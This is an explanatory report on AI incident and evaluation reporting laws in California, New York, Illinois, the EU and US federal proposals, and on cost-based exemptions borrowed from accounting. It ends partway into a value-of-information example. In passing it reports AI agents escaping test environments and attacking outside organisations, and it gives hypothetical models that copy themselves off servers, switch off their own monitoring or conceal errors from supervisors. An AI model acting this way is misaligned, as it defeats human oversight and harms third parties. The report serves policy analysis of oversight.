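# Cost-benefit thresholds and exemptions in mandatory AI incident and evaluation reporting

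## What AI developers must report, and to whom

Mandatory AI incident and evaluation reporting laws require companies that build the most capable AI models to tell a government, and sometimes the public, when a model has caused serious harm and how they tested it for dangerous abilities. California's law has been in force since January 2026, similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. Gathering the required information costs money, and some of it would help criminals if it got out, so lawmakers have to decide what developers may leave unreported and on what grounds.

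Suppose a developer runs an uplift study to learn whether its new model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus. It recruits a few hundred volunteers, gives half of them the model and the other half an ordinary search engine, and compares how well the two groups do in a laboratory. The study takes months and costs millions of dollars, and the volunteers with the model do clearly better. A full write-up would show an attacker which steps the model helps with most. As the law stands in December 2026, whether the company had to run the study, and whether and to whom it must report the result, depends on where it offers the model, how much revenue it has, and whether it has released the model yet.

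### Incidents, near misses and evaluations

Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, but definitions differ on what else counts. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, counts events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm". In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the definitions in use and found that most of those written for policy count only harm that has happened.

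A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a model's attempt to copy itself out of a company's servers that a firewall happens to block. Other dangerous industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent, as Sidhu and colleagues note. The laws use narrower terms than either "incident" or "near miss". The EU AI Act uses "serious incident", and the American state laws use "critical safety incident", which mostly covers death, injury or catastrophe that has already occurred, but also includes one kind of deception by a model.

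An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The virus study is a dangerous-capability evaluation. A developer who gets a positive result from such a test has learned what could go wrong before anything has. The state laws therefore cover incidents and evaluations in separate provisions, with different deadlines and recipients.

Emergency response is only one purpose of reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, presents California's law as a way out of a dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may prove wrong, but waiting for better evidence leaves people exposed. The law requires companies to produce some of that evidence in the meantime. On this view, a report can be useful even if nobody acts on it right away.

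### Gathering, keeping, filing and publishing

A reporting law can require a company to gather information, keep it, file it with an authority, or publish it. These four duties cost different amounts, and a legislature can impose any of them without the others. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) handles each of the four differently, according to the unofficial copy of its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

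Most of the money goes to gathering information, and under California's statute each developer in effect decides how much gathering is worth paying for. The statute doesn't list tests that a developer must run. It requires a large frontier developer (the size limits are given below) to write, publish and follow a framework, a document describing how it decides whether a model has catastrophic capabilities, what it does about them, and how it uses outside assessors. A company that commits in its framework to an uplift study before every release must therefore run one, while a company that commits only to a cheap written quiz need only give the quiz.

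The duty to gather information is even weaker for incidents. The reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and a company that monitors its models loosely will discover fewer. Large developers must describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, which helps a little. Even diligent monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative-AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases.

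Keeping records costs much less than reporting them. A developer that removes passages from a document it has to publish must keep the full version for five years. This rule applies only to those documents, so it does not cover a test that was never written into one.

By default, reports go only to the authority they are filed with. In California, developers file incident reports with the Office of Emergency Services. Large developers also send that office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Both the reports and the summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request.

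Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on it. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the role third parties played. It may redact information for several reasons, including to protect trade secrets and public safety.

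In the virus study, nobody has suffered harm, so no incident report is due. A large company that carried out the study under its framework must publish a summary of the study and its result, less any redactions, if it releases the model. If it keeps the model for its own staff, the quarterly filing covers risk "resulting from internal use", which does not clearly cover a study of what outsiders might do with the model, so the company could plausibly withhold the result. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue does not have to provide the summary or the quarterly filing, whether or not it releases the model. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, so in some cases a developer may lawfully stay silent but not issue a reassuring press release.

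### The state laws

In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer finds that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. A competent employee could complete it in an afternoon. The expense lies in detecting the incident and learning enough about it to know that it qualifies.

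Members of the public can also submit reports, but the office is required to review only those from developers. From 1 January 2027 the office will send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Outsiders will get most of their information from this report.

Governor Kathy Hochul finalized New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in March 2026 by signing amendments that aligned its main definitions and size limits with California's. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* points out that New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. The starting point also differs. According to the National Law Review, the 72 hours run from when a developer determines that a critical safety incident occurred, or learns facts that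 support a reasonable belief that it did, so a company that waits for its investigation to finish may miss the deadline. Like California, New York has a 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

In New York, developers report to DIGIT, a new office inside the state's Department of Financial Services. It opened an online portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers must register there by 1 January. They must also submit summaries of internal-use risk within 30 days of the end of each quarter. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general has set up a dedicated enforcement unit. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, the public will not see the incident reports, because New York's public-records law does not cover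 them, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), a blog post that quotes the statute.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315 (SB 315). It has the same "reasonable belief" trigger and 72-hour deadline, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Large developers must also hire an outside auditor each year to check their compliance, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini calls a first for a US state AI law. They must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and keep the unredacted copy for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the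 Bar on Frontier AI*. Incident reporting starts on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties start in 2028, and three similar state laws amount to a de facto national standard because developers release their models nationwide.

California may soon tighten its incident reporting rules. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set standards for AI auditors and create a state registry of them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law changes the duty to report incidents within 15 days. Nine days later, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their test environments and attacked outside organisations, Newsom ordered state agencies to propose ways to bring such loss-of-control events under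 the reporting duty, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* summarised the resulting recommendations in November, which include requiring wider incident reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. These remain proposals, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

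| Law | Who reports incidents | Deadline | Recipient | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, an appropriate authority | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | DIGIT; for the 24-hour rule, an appropriate authority | Starts 1 January 2027 |
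| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Starts 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
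| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authorities | Probably little effect before December 2027 |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act imposes two incident-reporting duties, each on a different group of companies. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes such risk when training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must also document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. The evaluation duty differs most from the American state laws, because it applies regardless of what a company has promised in its own documents.

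Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Code sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Signatories also give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and evaluations around the time of release, and publish a summarised version only where reducing the risk requires it. Under the Code, the company with the virus study would file its findings with the regulator but might publish little.

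Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are finished applications in fields such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. Its deadlines, which are close to the Code's, are two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 otherwise. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offered providers a draft form and draft advice, written on the expectation that the duty would apply from August 2026.

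An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), it postpones the main requirements for high-risk systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those that form part of regulated products such as medical devices. The reporting duty in Article 73 is in a later chapter, outside the postponed sections. But those sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so the duty will probably cover almost no systems until those rules apply.

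The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses that the duties on general-purpose models stayed on schedule, despite headlines about delay. The Omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, which can now carry out inspections and compel companies to produce information. Those powers matter for the virus study because an authority that can demand a document has less need for a rule requiring every developer to submit it.

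### The federal position in the United States

No federal statute requires AI developers to report incidents. An executive order of June 2026 invites companies to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, but states that nothing in the programme is mandatory, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the final text of a voluntary federal framework has no process for public incident reporting. It added that the state laws do not cover events like that summer's break-in by an OpenAI agent at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

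On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The signatories committed to internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the arrangement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements; Trump called it morally binding. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December and minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The accord thus calls for companies to gather a good deal of information and report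 it to their own boards. None of the published milestones involves telling the government or the public about an incident.

In November, Trump's AI task force heard about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Pressure for the standards arose, according to the same article, because OpenAI and other firms had disclosed a series of break-outs by their agents, often weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

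One of the bills before Congress is the AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in June 2026. The Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* says the Department of Commerce would designate which models are capable enough to be covered, and their developers would report to it within seven days of discovering dangerous activity. Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours. The bill defines an incident much more broadly than the states do, since it includes the discovery of certain dangerous capabilities as well as harm. The virus study could well count as a reportable incident on the day the results came in.

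A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would also require developers to report safety incidents. It belongs to a package that would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, told Saxena (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026) that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters under it. If California's SB 53 stays in force, it allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of its own, which would save developers from filing twice.

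### Size limits as an exemption from cost

The state laws use two numerical thresholds to exempt nearly every AI company from reporting, before any developer argues that a particular test is too expensive to report.

The first threshold is computing power. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second and running continuously, would take about 116 days to reach that total. A company below the threshold has no obligations under these laws, and buying an AI product does not by itself make a business subject to them.

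The other threshold is revenue. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Falling below this threshold exempts a developer from fewer duties than falling below the first. In California and New York, a smaller frontier developer must still report critical safety incidents and publish the basic transparency report, but it is exempt from the duties that cost the most to meet, which are the framework, the published summaries of evaluations and the quarterly filings.

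The opening findings of California's SB 53 include the aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records that the revenue test was added to the bill, at $100 million, to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. The threshold later rose to $500 million. If writing a framework, testing against it and filing the summaries costs $5 million a year regardless of a firm's size, that is 1% of revenue for a company at the threshold and 25% for one with revenue of $20 million. If the smaller company's models are also less dangerous, its reports are less useful to the people who would read them.

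The revenue test is hardest to justify for a company that meets the computing threshold but not the revenue one. Such a company has already paid for an enormous training run, and its model may be as capable as any on the market. New York's legislature first based its threshold on what a developer spent on computing, then dropped that approach to match California, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Computing spending is at least tied to the model, while revenue reflects the owner's ability to pay, and a well-funded newcomer with few customers can spend heavily on computing while earning little. The California Legislature acknowledged part of this problem in its findings, writing that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may then be needed.

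Computing power is also an imperfect guide. A developer can obtain similar abilities with far less computation through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. Both numbers are still useful because a company can calculate them easily and an outsider can check them. SB 53 tells California's Department of Technology to review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and to consider whether a developer can know before training begins if the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether others can verify the answer. A threshold based on capability, such as the one in Moran's bill, would follow the danger more closely. But someone would have to run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether the duty applied, and a size limit exists to avoid that expense.

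## The rule that information may be left out when it costs more than it is worth

A size limit exempts whole companies, but lawmakers could instead exempt particular pieces of information when gathering them costs more than they are worth to users. Users here are the regulators, other developers, customers, researchers and members of the public who act on what a developer reports. Accountants already have a similar rule, called the cost constraint.

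### The cost constraint in accounting

The two boards that write most of the world's rules for company accounts hold that the benefits of reporting a piece of information must justify the costs. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes the IFRS standards, which most countries outside the United States have adopted in some form, and the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the American ones. The boards developed their theory of useful information together, so the same constraint appears in the *Conceptual Framework* of the IFRS Foundation, the IASB's parent body, and in FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018).

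The boards count costs to readers as well as to the company. The company does most of the collecting, processing, checking and distributing of information, but readers spend time and money analysing it. If the company leaves out something they need, they pay to find it elsewhere or to estimate it. In the boards' view, readers ultimately bear the company's costs too, because a company that spends more on its accounts has less to return to its investors. The benefits of reporting are better-informed decisions by individual investors and lenders and, through them, cheaper capital for the whole economy.

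The boards give full weight only to the readers for whom the accounts are meant, who are existing and potential investors, lenders and other creditors. Many of them cannot demand information from the company directly. Regulators and the general public may also find the accounts useful, but the boards do not write the rules for them. A cost constraint for AI would have to give the public full weight too, because most of the people an engineered virus might kill would not be shareholders in the company whose model helped to make it.

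The board applies the constraint while it is drafting a standard. It asks companies, users, auditors and academics what costs and benefits they expect, then judges whether the benefits are likely to justify the costs, usually from a mix of numbers and opinion. FASB also runs field tests and sends out questionnaires, and it says the replies have led to changes that made proposed rules cheaper without losing much of their benefit. Once the standard is in force, a company must make a required disclosure even if it thinks the disclosure costs more than it is worth, because the IFRS framework is not a standard and does not override any standard.

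The boards explain this arrangement by saying that the estimates are subjective. Different people will value the same disclosure differently, so a board considers financial reporting in general and not just one company at a time. It may still set lighter rules for some groups, for instance because they are small or raise money privately. There are two other good reasons to keep the decision away from the company. The company pays the cost immediately while outsiders get most of the benefit, which gives it a motive to decide against disclosure. Information is also more useful when readers can compare it across companies, and an investor looking at ten firms learns much less from a figure that four of them chose to omit.

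### Undue cost or effort

The *IFRS for SMEs Accounting Standard* (2025), the IASB's simplified standard for small and medium-sized companies, allows a company's own management to invoke an "undue cost or effort" exemption from some requirements. For example, a fruit grower accounts for its trees separately from the crop on them only if it can measure the trees separately without undue cost or effort.

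Management has to consider how the missing information could affect users' decisions. The exemption is available only if the extra cost, such as a valuer's fee, or the extra work by employees "substantially exceeds" the benefit to users. If the exemption also covers later measurements, management must decide again each time, using the information it has then. In nearly every case the company must also disclose that it used the exemption and explain why, so readers of the accounts know that something is missing and can ask about it.

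The IASB justifies a lower bar for these companies on the grounds that they are not accountable to public stakeholders. The main readers of a family firm's accounts may be its owners and its bank, and both can usually ask the firm directly for what they need. Frontier developers are in nearly the opposite position, because the reports that matter most concern harm to strangers. If a legislature copied the exemption for them anyway, the part most worth copying would be the duty to disclose its use. A developer that skipped the laboratory study of how much its model helps with viruses would have to say so publicly and explain why the cost was too high.

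### Practical utility

American federal law applies a test to the agency that wants the information. Congress passed the Paperwork Reduction Act in 1980 and renewed it in 1995, partly out of concern that agencies were making businesses and individuals spend too much time on forms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* (2024). Under section 3508 of the *Paperwork Reduction Act* (United States Code), before an agency collects information, the director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget must decide whether the agency needs it to do its job and whether it will have "practical utility". If the director finds the collection unnecessary for any reason, the agency may not go ahead.

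The statutory definition of practical utility, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Paperwork Reduction Act*, is the agency's ability to use information, especially to process it in a timely and useful way. The Office of Management and Budget's *§ 1320.3 Definitions* (2011) is stricter and defines the term as the "actual, not merely the theoretical or potential, usefulness" of information. The office considers how accurate and reliable the information is, and whether the agency has shown that it will use the information in time. When a rule requires companies to publish something, the office considers whether members of the public could receive and process it.

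This test is narrower than the cost constraint because it concerns only the benefit. Even a five-minute form fails if nobody at the agency will read it, while an expensive study can pass if the agency has staff who understand it and a decision that depends on it. The test would be hard to apply to near-miss reports, whose value often appears only after years of collecting them. Ziosi and colleagues defend California's law partly as a way to build up evidence for later policy. An agency making that case to the budget office would need to name an actual use for the collected reports.

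The Act binds federal agencies, so it would normally apply to the Department of Commerce if Congress passed Representative Moran's bill, but it does not affect California's Office of Emergency Services. The Act generally covers requests to ten or more persons. An AI rule would meet that threshold even though few companies train frontier models, because the regulation treats any reporting requirement in a generally applicable rule as reaching ten persons.

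The regulation also lets an agency, when counting costs, leave out work that companies would do anyway in the normal course of business, if the agency can show that the work is usual and customary. Suppose a developer spends $3 million on a virus study because its own safety staff want the result, and $20,000 on summarising the study for a regulator. Under this approach, the reporting rule costs $20,000. A developer that cited the $3 million as a reason not to file the summary would be counting money it had already decided to spend.

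### Materiality, proportionality and impossibility

Companies have other grounds for leaving information out, and people often run them together with cost.

Materiality depends on whether information could affect a decision, whatever it costs to produce. The IASB considers information material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could plausibly affect what the main users of the accounts decide. FASB, following American securities law, considers it material if it would probably have changed or influenced the judgment of a reasonable person relying on the report. Suppose a developer has published its model's score on a general-knowledge quiz as 81.3% when the score was 81.4%. Correcting the error would cost nothing, but it is immaterial because no user would act differently. The result of the virus study is material even if the study cost $50 million. FASB describes cost as a characteristic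 of the process that provides information, not of the information itself.

Materiality depends on circumstances as well as size. A regulator would want to know that a model had switched off its own monitoring for ten seconds, even if nobody was harmed. Both accounting boards therefore leave materiality to the reporting company instead of setting a general threshold. FASB adds that an authority that imposes a materiality rule replaces individual judgments with a collective judgment that is not always better. So the board decides what kinds of information are worth their cost, and the company decides which of its own facts are significant enough to include.

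Proportionality is a legal principle under which a measure should be no heavier than its purpose requires. It considers burdens other than money, and depends partly on whether a lighter measure would do. For example, a state that wanted to catch criminals who use AI could order developers to hand over every customer's conversations. Complying might be cheap, since developers may already store the conversations, and the police might well find evidence of crimes. The order would still be disproportionate if reports on suspicious accounts would work nearly as well without exposing other customers' private lives. California's legislators used the idea in the findings of SB 53, writing that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", but this statement does not exempt anyone from reporting.

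Some information cannot be obtained at any price. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives an example relevant to the computing thresholds in these laws. A developer that uses another company's closed model often cannot find out exactly how much computation that company used to answer its queries. The paper recommends letting the developer make a reasonable estimate, provided it documents and justifies the estimate in a report that others can audit. The IASB's standard for small companies also requires an explanation when a company finds it impracticable to rearrange last year's figures to match this year's layout.

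When an organization can't provide the information a rule requires, it often still has to answer in another form, and the same can be true when the information is too expensive to produce. FASB describes cases where a simpler method yields essentially the same information at lower cost, with slightly less precision. A developer that cannot justify the cost of a study with several hundred volunteers might be able to justify one with 60.

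### Cost exemptions in the AI laws

California's SB 53 contains no explicit exemption for cost. In AGORA's copy of the text, developers may redact published documents only to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The duty to report critical safety incidents has no exception for reports that are costly to prepare.

The Legislature dealt with cost in other ways, by setting a revenue test, requiring only a short incident report, and letting large developers choose their own evaluations. A developer that has promised an expensive evaluation in its framework can change the framework, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. This requirement comes closest to the IASB's procedure for undue cost or effort, because the developer has to give its reasons in public. The statute sets no standard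 for how good those reasons must be.

The evidence on the other laws comes from secondary sources. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes that state's incident reporting duty without mentioning any exception for cost. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) doesn't mention one either in its account of New York's 24-hour rule. Law firms' summaries sometimes omit exceptions, so a developer in either state would need to check the enacted text before assuming there is none. The same caution applies to the EU, where the duties depend on a model's capability, a system's use and the seriousness of the harm.

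### The argument for a cost constraint on AI reports

Should legislatures add an exemption? The case for one rests on four premises.

1. A report matters only through the decisions it changes.
2. Someone can compare the costs and benefits of a report before the developer gathers the information.
3. Whoever applies the rule can see both the costs and the benefits.
4. Nobody has a right to the information regardless of what it costs.

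If all of these are true, the law should not require a report that costs more than it is worth, because producing it takes money and skilled staff without enough return, and nobody loses anything if it is left out. The argument also assumes that a dollar of cost to a developer can be weighed against a dollar of benefit to somebody else, which many people would dispute.

### Reports and decisions

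Accounting theory also measures information by its use in decisions. Both boards call information relevant if it is capable of making a difference to a user's decision. An international framework from 1989 required that it actually make a difference. FASB explains that the boards dropped this requirement because users draw on many sources at once, so the effect of one item on a decision is "difficult, if not impossible, to determine, even after the fact". A board can more easily establish whether an item could make a difference, because it can ask the users.

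Similarly, if an AI regulator delays a model's release after reading six evaluations and a newspaper story and talking to the developer, nobody can say how much the fourth evaluation contributed to the decision. If a report were exempt unless its users could prove it had changed a decision, almost every report would be exempt.

The premise also looks too narrow when a report only confirms what people already believed. Suppose the virus study finds that the model gives amateurs no help, and the company releases the model as planned. The study was still worth paying for, because a different result might have led the company to hold the model back. A study's value depends on all the results it might produce, judged before anyone knows which one it will be. Economists have a standard way to calculate this, called the value of information. A developer should therefore not be able to wait for an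 unsurprising result and then claim that reporting it isn't worth the effort.

Reporting duties also change the developer's own decisions. A manager who knows that the company must tell the state about any loss of control that injures someone has a reason to pay for better containment now. This benefit can arise even if no incident happens and no official reads a report. It is consistent with the premise that reporting has value through the decisions it changes, provided that anyone weighing the costs and benefits includes the reporting company's decisions.

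### Incidents whose importance is unknown

Costs and benefits are much harder to compare in advance for incidents than for company accounts. An accounting board knows roughly what a lease or a pension is before it writes a rule about reporting them. A developer whose logs show an AI agent connecting to an unfamiliar server may be looking at a misconfigured script or at the start of an escape. It has to investigate to find out which, and investigating is the expensive part. The objection, then, is that a cost test requires the developer to know what the information is worth before paying to find out what it is.

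The best reply is that nobody has to value each case separately. Insurers price policies from the record of many houses without knowing which ones will burn down. A regulator could likewise find out how often alerts of a given type turn out to be serious, and set the duty for that type. It could also split investigations into stages. Suppose a developer's monitors raise 1,000 alerts a year, of which five are serious, and a full investigation costs $50,000. Investigating every alert would cost $50 million. If a first look at $500 an alert narrows the field to 50, the total falls to $3 million, with $500,000 for the first looks and $2.5 million for the full investigations. This is a real saving only if the 50 include all five serious alerts.

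The state laws already let developers report in stages. In California, a developer can file a short first report and amend it if it learns more, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes a similar option in New York. Skadden notes that in Illinois a "reasonable belief" is enough to start the reporting period, so the developer cannot wait for certainty. These rules make the first report easy to produce and lower the risk that a developer dismisses an event too early.

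The reply is weaker for events of a new kind. When an AI agent first broke out of a test environment, there was no record of earlier cases, so a rule based on past frequencies would have given the alert little weight. Staged reporting also doesn't specify how thoroughly a developer must investigate, and a company that never investigates may never acquire a reasonable belief. A cost limit on investigation therefore needs to include a minimum level of investigation for every alert of a potentially grave type, regardless of what the company expects to find.

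### Who can see the costs and the benefits

A developer knows better than anyone what a study or an investigation will cost it, but far less about what the result is worth to others. If five developers each notice that their models sometimes conceal errors from the people supervising them, each may reasonably think its own case trivial. A regulator with all five reports could recognise a flaw in a training method that the developers share. No developer could have judged the value of its own report, because that value depended on what the other four reported.

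The regulator can judge how it would use the information and can ask other users, but it depends on developers for cost estimates, and they have a strong incentive to exaggerate. Field tests like FASB's help, because a board that watches several companies try out a draft rule learns what the rule costs in practice. Excluding usual and customary work, as the federal definition of burden does, also helps, because developers then can't count work they would do anyway.

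The premise therefore holds, imperfectly, for a public body that consults both sides before writing a rule for a whole class of reports, but not for a developer deciding alone about its own incident. The report might embarrass that developer, which could withhold information for strategic reasons and claim that it was avoiding unnecessary costs.

### When developers pay and others benefit

The people who pay for the information in company accounts are, roughly, the people who read it. Investors who insist on a disclosure that costs more than it is worth therefore lose money, which gives them some reason to limit what they ask for. AI reporting lacks this check, because the developer and its investors and customers pay, while much of the benefit goes to people who have never used the model. The IASB has met the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In explaining one of its standards, it wrote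 that costs "do not necessarily fall on those who enjoy the benefits", and gave this as a reason why a cost-benefit test is hard to apply in any particular case.

Both sides can base an objection on this. Developers can argue that the public will demand endless studies if someone else pays for them. Their critics can argue that the comparison is unfair because it lets a company's savings outweigh the safety of strangers who get none of those savings.

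The best reply to both is that a total can be worth knowing even when the gains and losses fall on different people. If a $3 million study prevents an expected $30 million of harm, society is better off with the study, whoever pays for it. If the expected benefit is only $30,000, the company would protect more people by spending the money on something else. But skipping the study may not save society money. If ten universities each spend $1 million trying to learn what the developer could have found out for $3 million, society has paid more than three times as much. The company that creates a risk and profits from it is the natural candidate to bear the expense.

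This answers the developers better than it answers the critics, because a company excused from a $3 million study may not spend the money on protecting anyone. A legislature could allow for that by granting an exemption only where the cost greatly exceeds the benefit, much as the IASB requires in its standard for small companies. It could also make developers show that they had spent the savings on a safeguard of equal or greater value. The unequal distribution of costs and benefits most clearly rules out letting developers decide close cases for themselves.

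### A right to know

The remaining premise is that nobody has a right to the information if it costs more than it is worth. Many people would reject this premise. People generally think a patient with an untreatable illness is entitled to the diagnosis, although it may not change any decision about treatment. By the same reasoning, people whom a company exposes to a serious danger are entitled to know about it, even if a calculation shows that they would do nothing with the knowledge.

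California's findings give this view limited support. The Legislature wrote that public trust would benefit from access to information about frontier AI, that transparency can advance accountability, and that mandatory reporting is required to give the government and the public timely and accurate information. These are mostly claims about the benefits of disclosure, so they fit within a cost-benefit comparison. The Legislature also exempted incident reports from public-records requests, which suggests it did not think every resident had a right to read them. Accounting similarly combines accountability with a cost-benefit test. The IASB includes providing information "needed to hold management to account" among the purposes of its standards, but still subjects that information to the cost constraint.

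The best reply to the objection distinguishes disclosing what a company already knows from finding out something new. The patient has a strong claim to a diagnosis that the doctor has already made, but a much less plausible claim to every test that medicine can offer, at any price. If a developer has finished its virus study, telling the regulator the result costs little, so the right and the cost test both support disclosure. They conflict only over studies that nobody has run, where the right is weakest.

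A developer's duty to disclose still extends beyond what it already knows. Someone who digs a trench across a public footpath has to look for dangers to passers-by as well as report honestly the ones he notices. A developer that releases a model with possible biological abilities is in a similar position, and it would be perverse if the company that had looked least also had the least to disclose. The rule that information may be left out when it costs more than it is worth therefore does not hold in general. It is reasonable for the fifth repetition of a test, or for a more precise version of a figure that users already have. But people are entitled to a basic check on whether a model could help to kill large numbers of people, and those injured by an incident are entitled to be told about it, even if the information costs more than it is worth.

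## Measuring what a report is worth and what it costs

To weigh a report's cost against its benefit, a legislature needs an estimate of each. Decision theory has a standard way to estimate the benefit, and American agencies have published cost estimates for two reporting rules.

### The value of information

In 1966 Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, showed how to put a figure on how much a report improves a decision. Start with the best decision available without the report and work out its expected cost, which is the average over everything that might turn out to be true, weighted by probability. Then list what the report might say, find the best decision in each case, and average the costs of those decisions in the same way. The value of the information is the difference:

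V = minₐ E[C(a, θ)] − Σₛ P(s) × minₐ E[C(a, θ) | s]

Here a is the action, θ (theta) is the true state of the world, C is the resulting cost, and s is the report's content. V is the most that a decision-maker who cares only about expected cost should pay for the report before seeing it. For a single reader who pays nothing to read the report, V can't be negative, because the reader can always ignore it and do what they would have done anyway. The report's value to society as a whole can be negative, since a criminal may also read it.

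In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed that one source of information is at least as useful as another to everyone, whatever their beliefs and stakes, only when the second is a garbled version of the first. Someone with the first source could then produce the second by blurring or deleting details. California's planned annual summary of incidents is garbled in this sense, because the state will make it by aggregating and anonymising individual reports. Anyone who could read the originals for free would do at least as well with them as with the summary. Most pairs of reports can't be ranked this way for every reader. For example, an insurer would rather have a list of injuries and dates, while an engineer would rather have a technical log of the same events.

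### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, several developers have trained their models by the same method, and a regulator thinks there is a 5% chance that the method has left a dangerous flaw in all the models. If the flaw exists and nobody fixes it, it will cause $200 million in losses. The regulator can order a $20 million fix that removes the danger completely.

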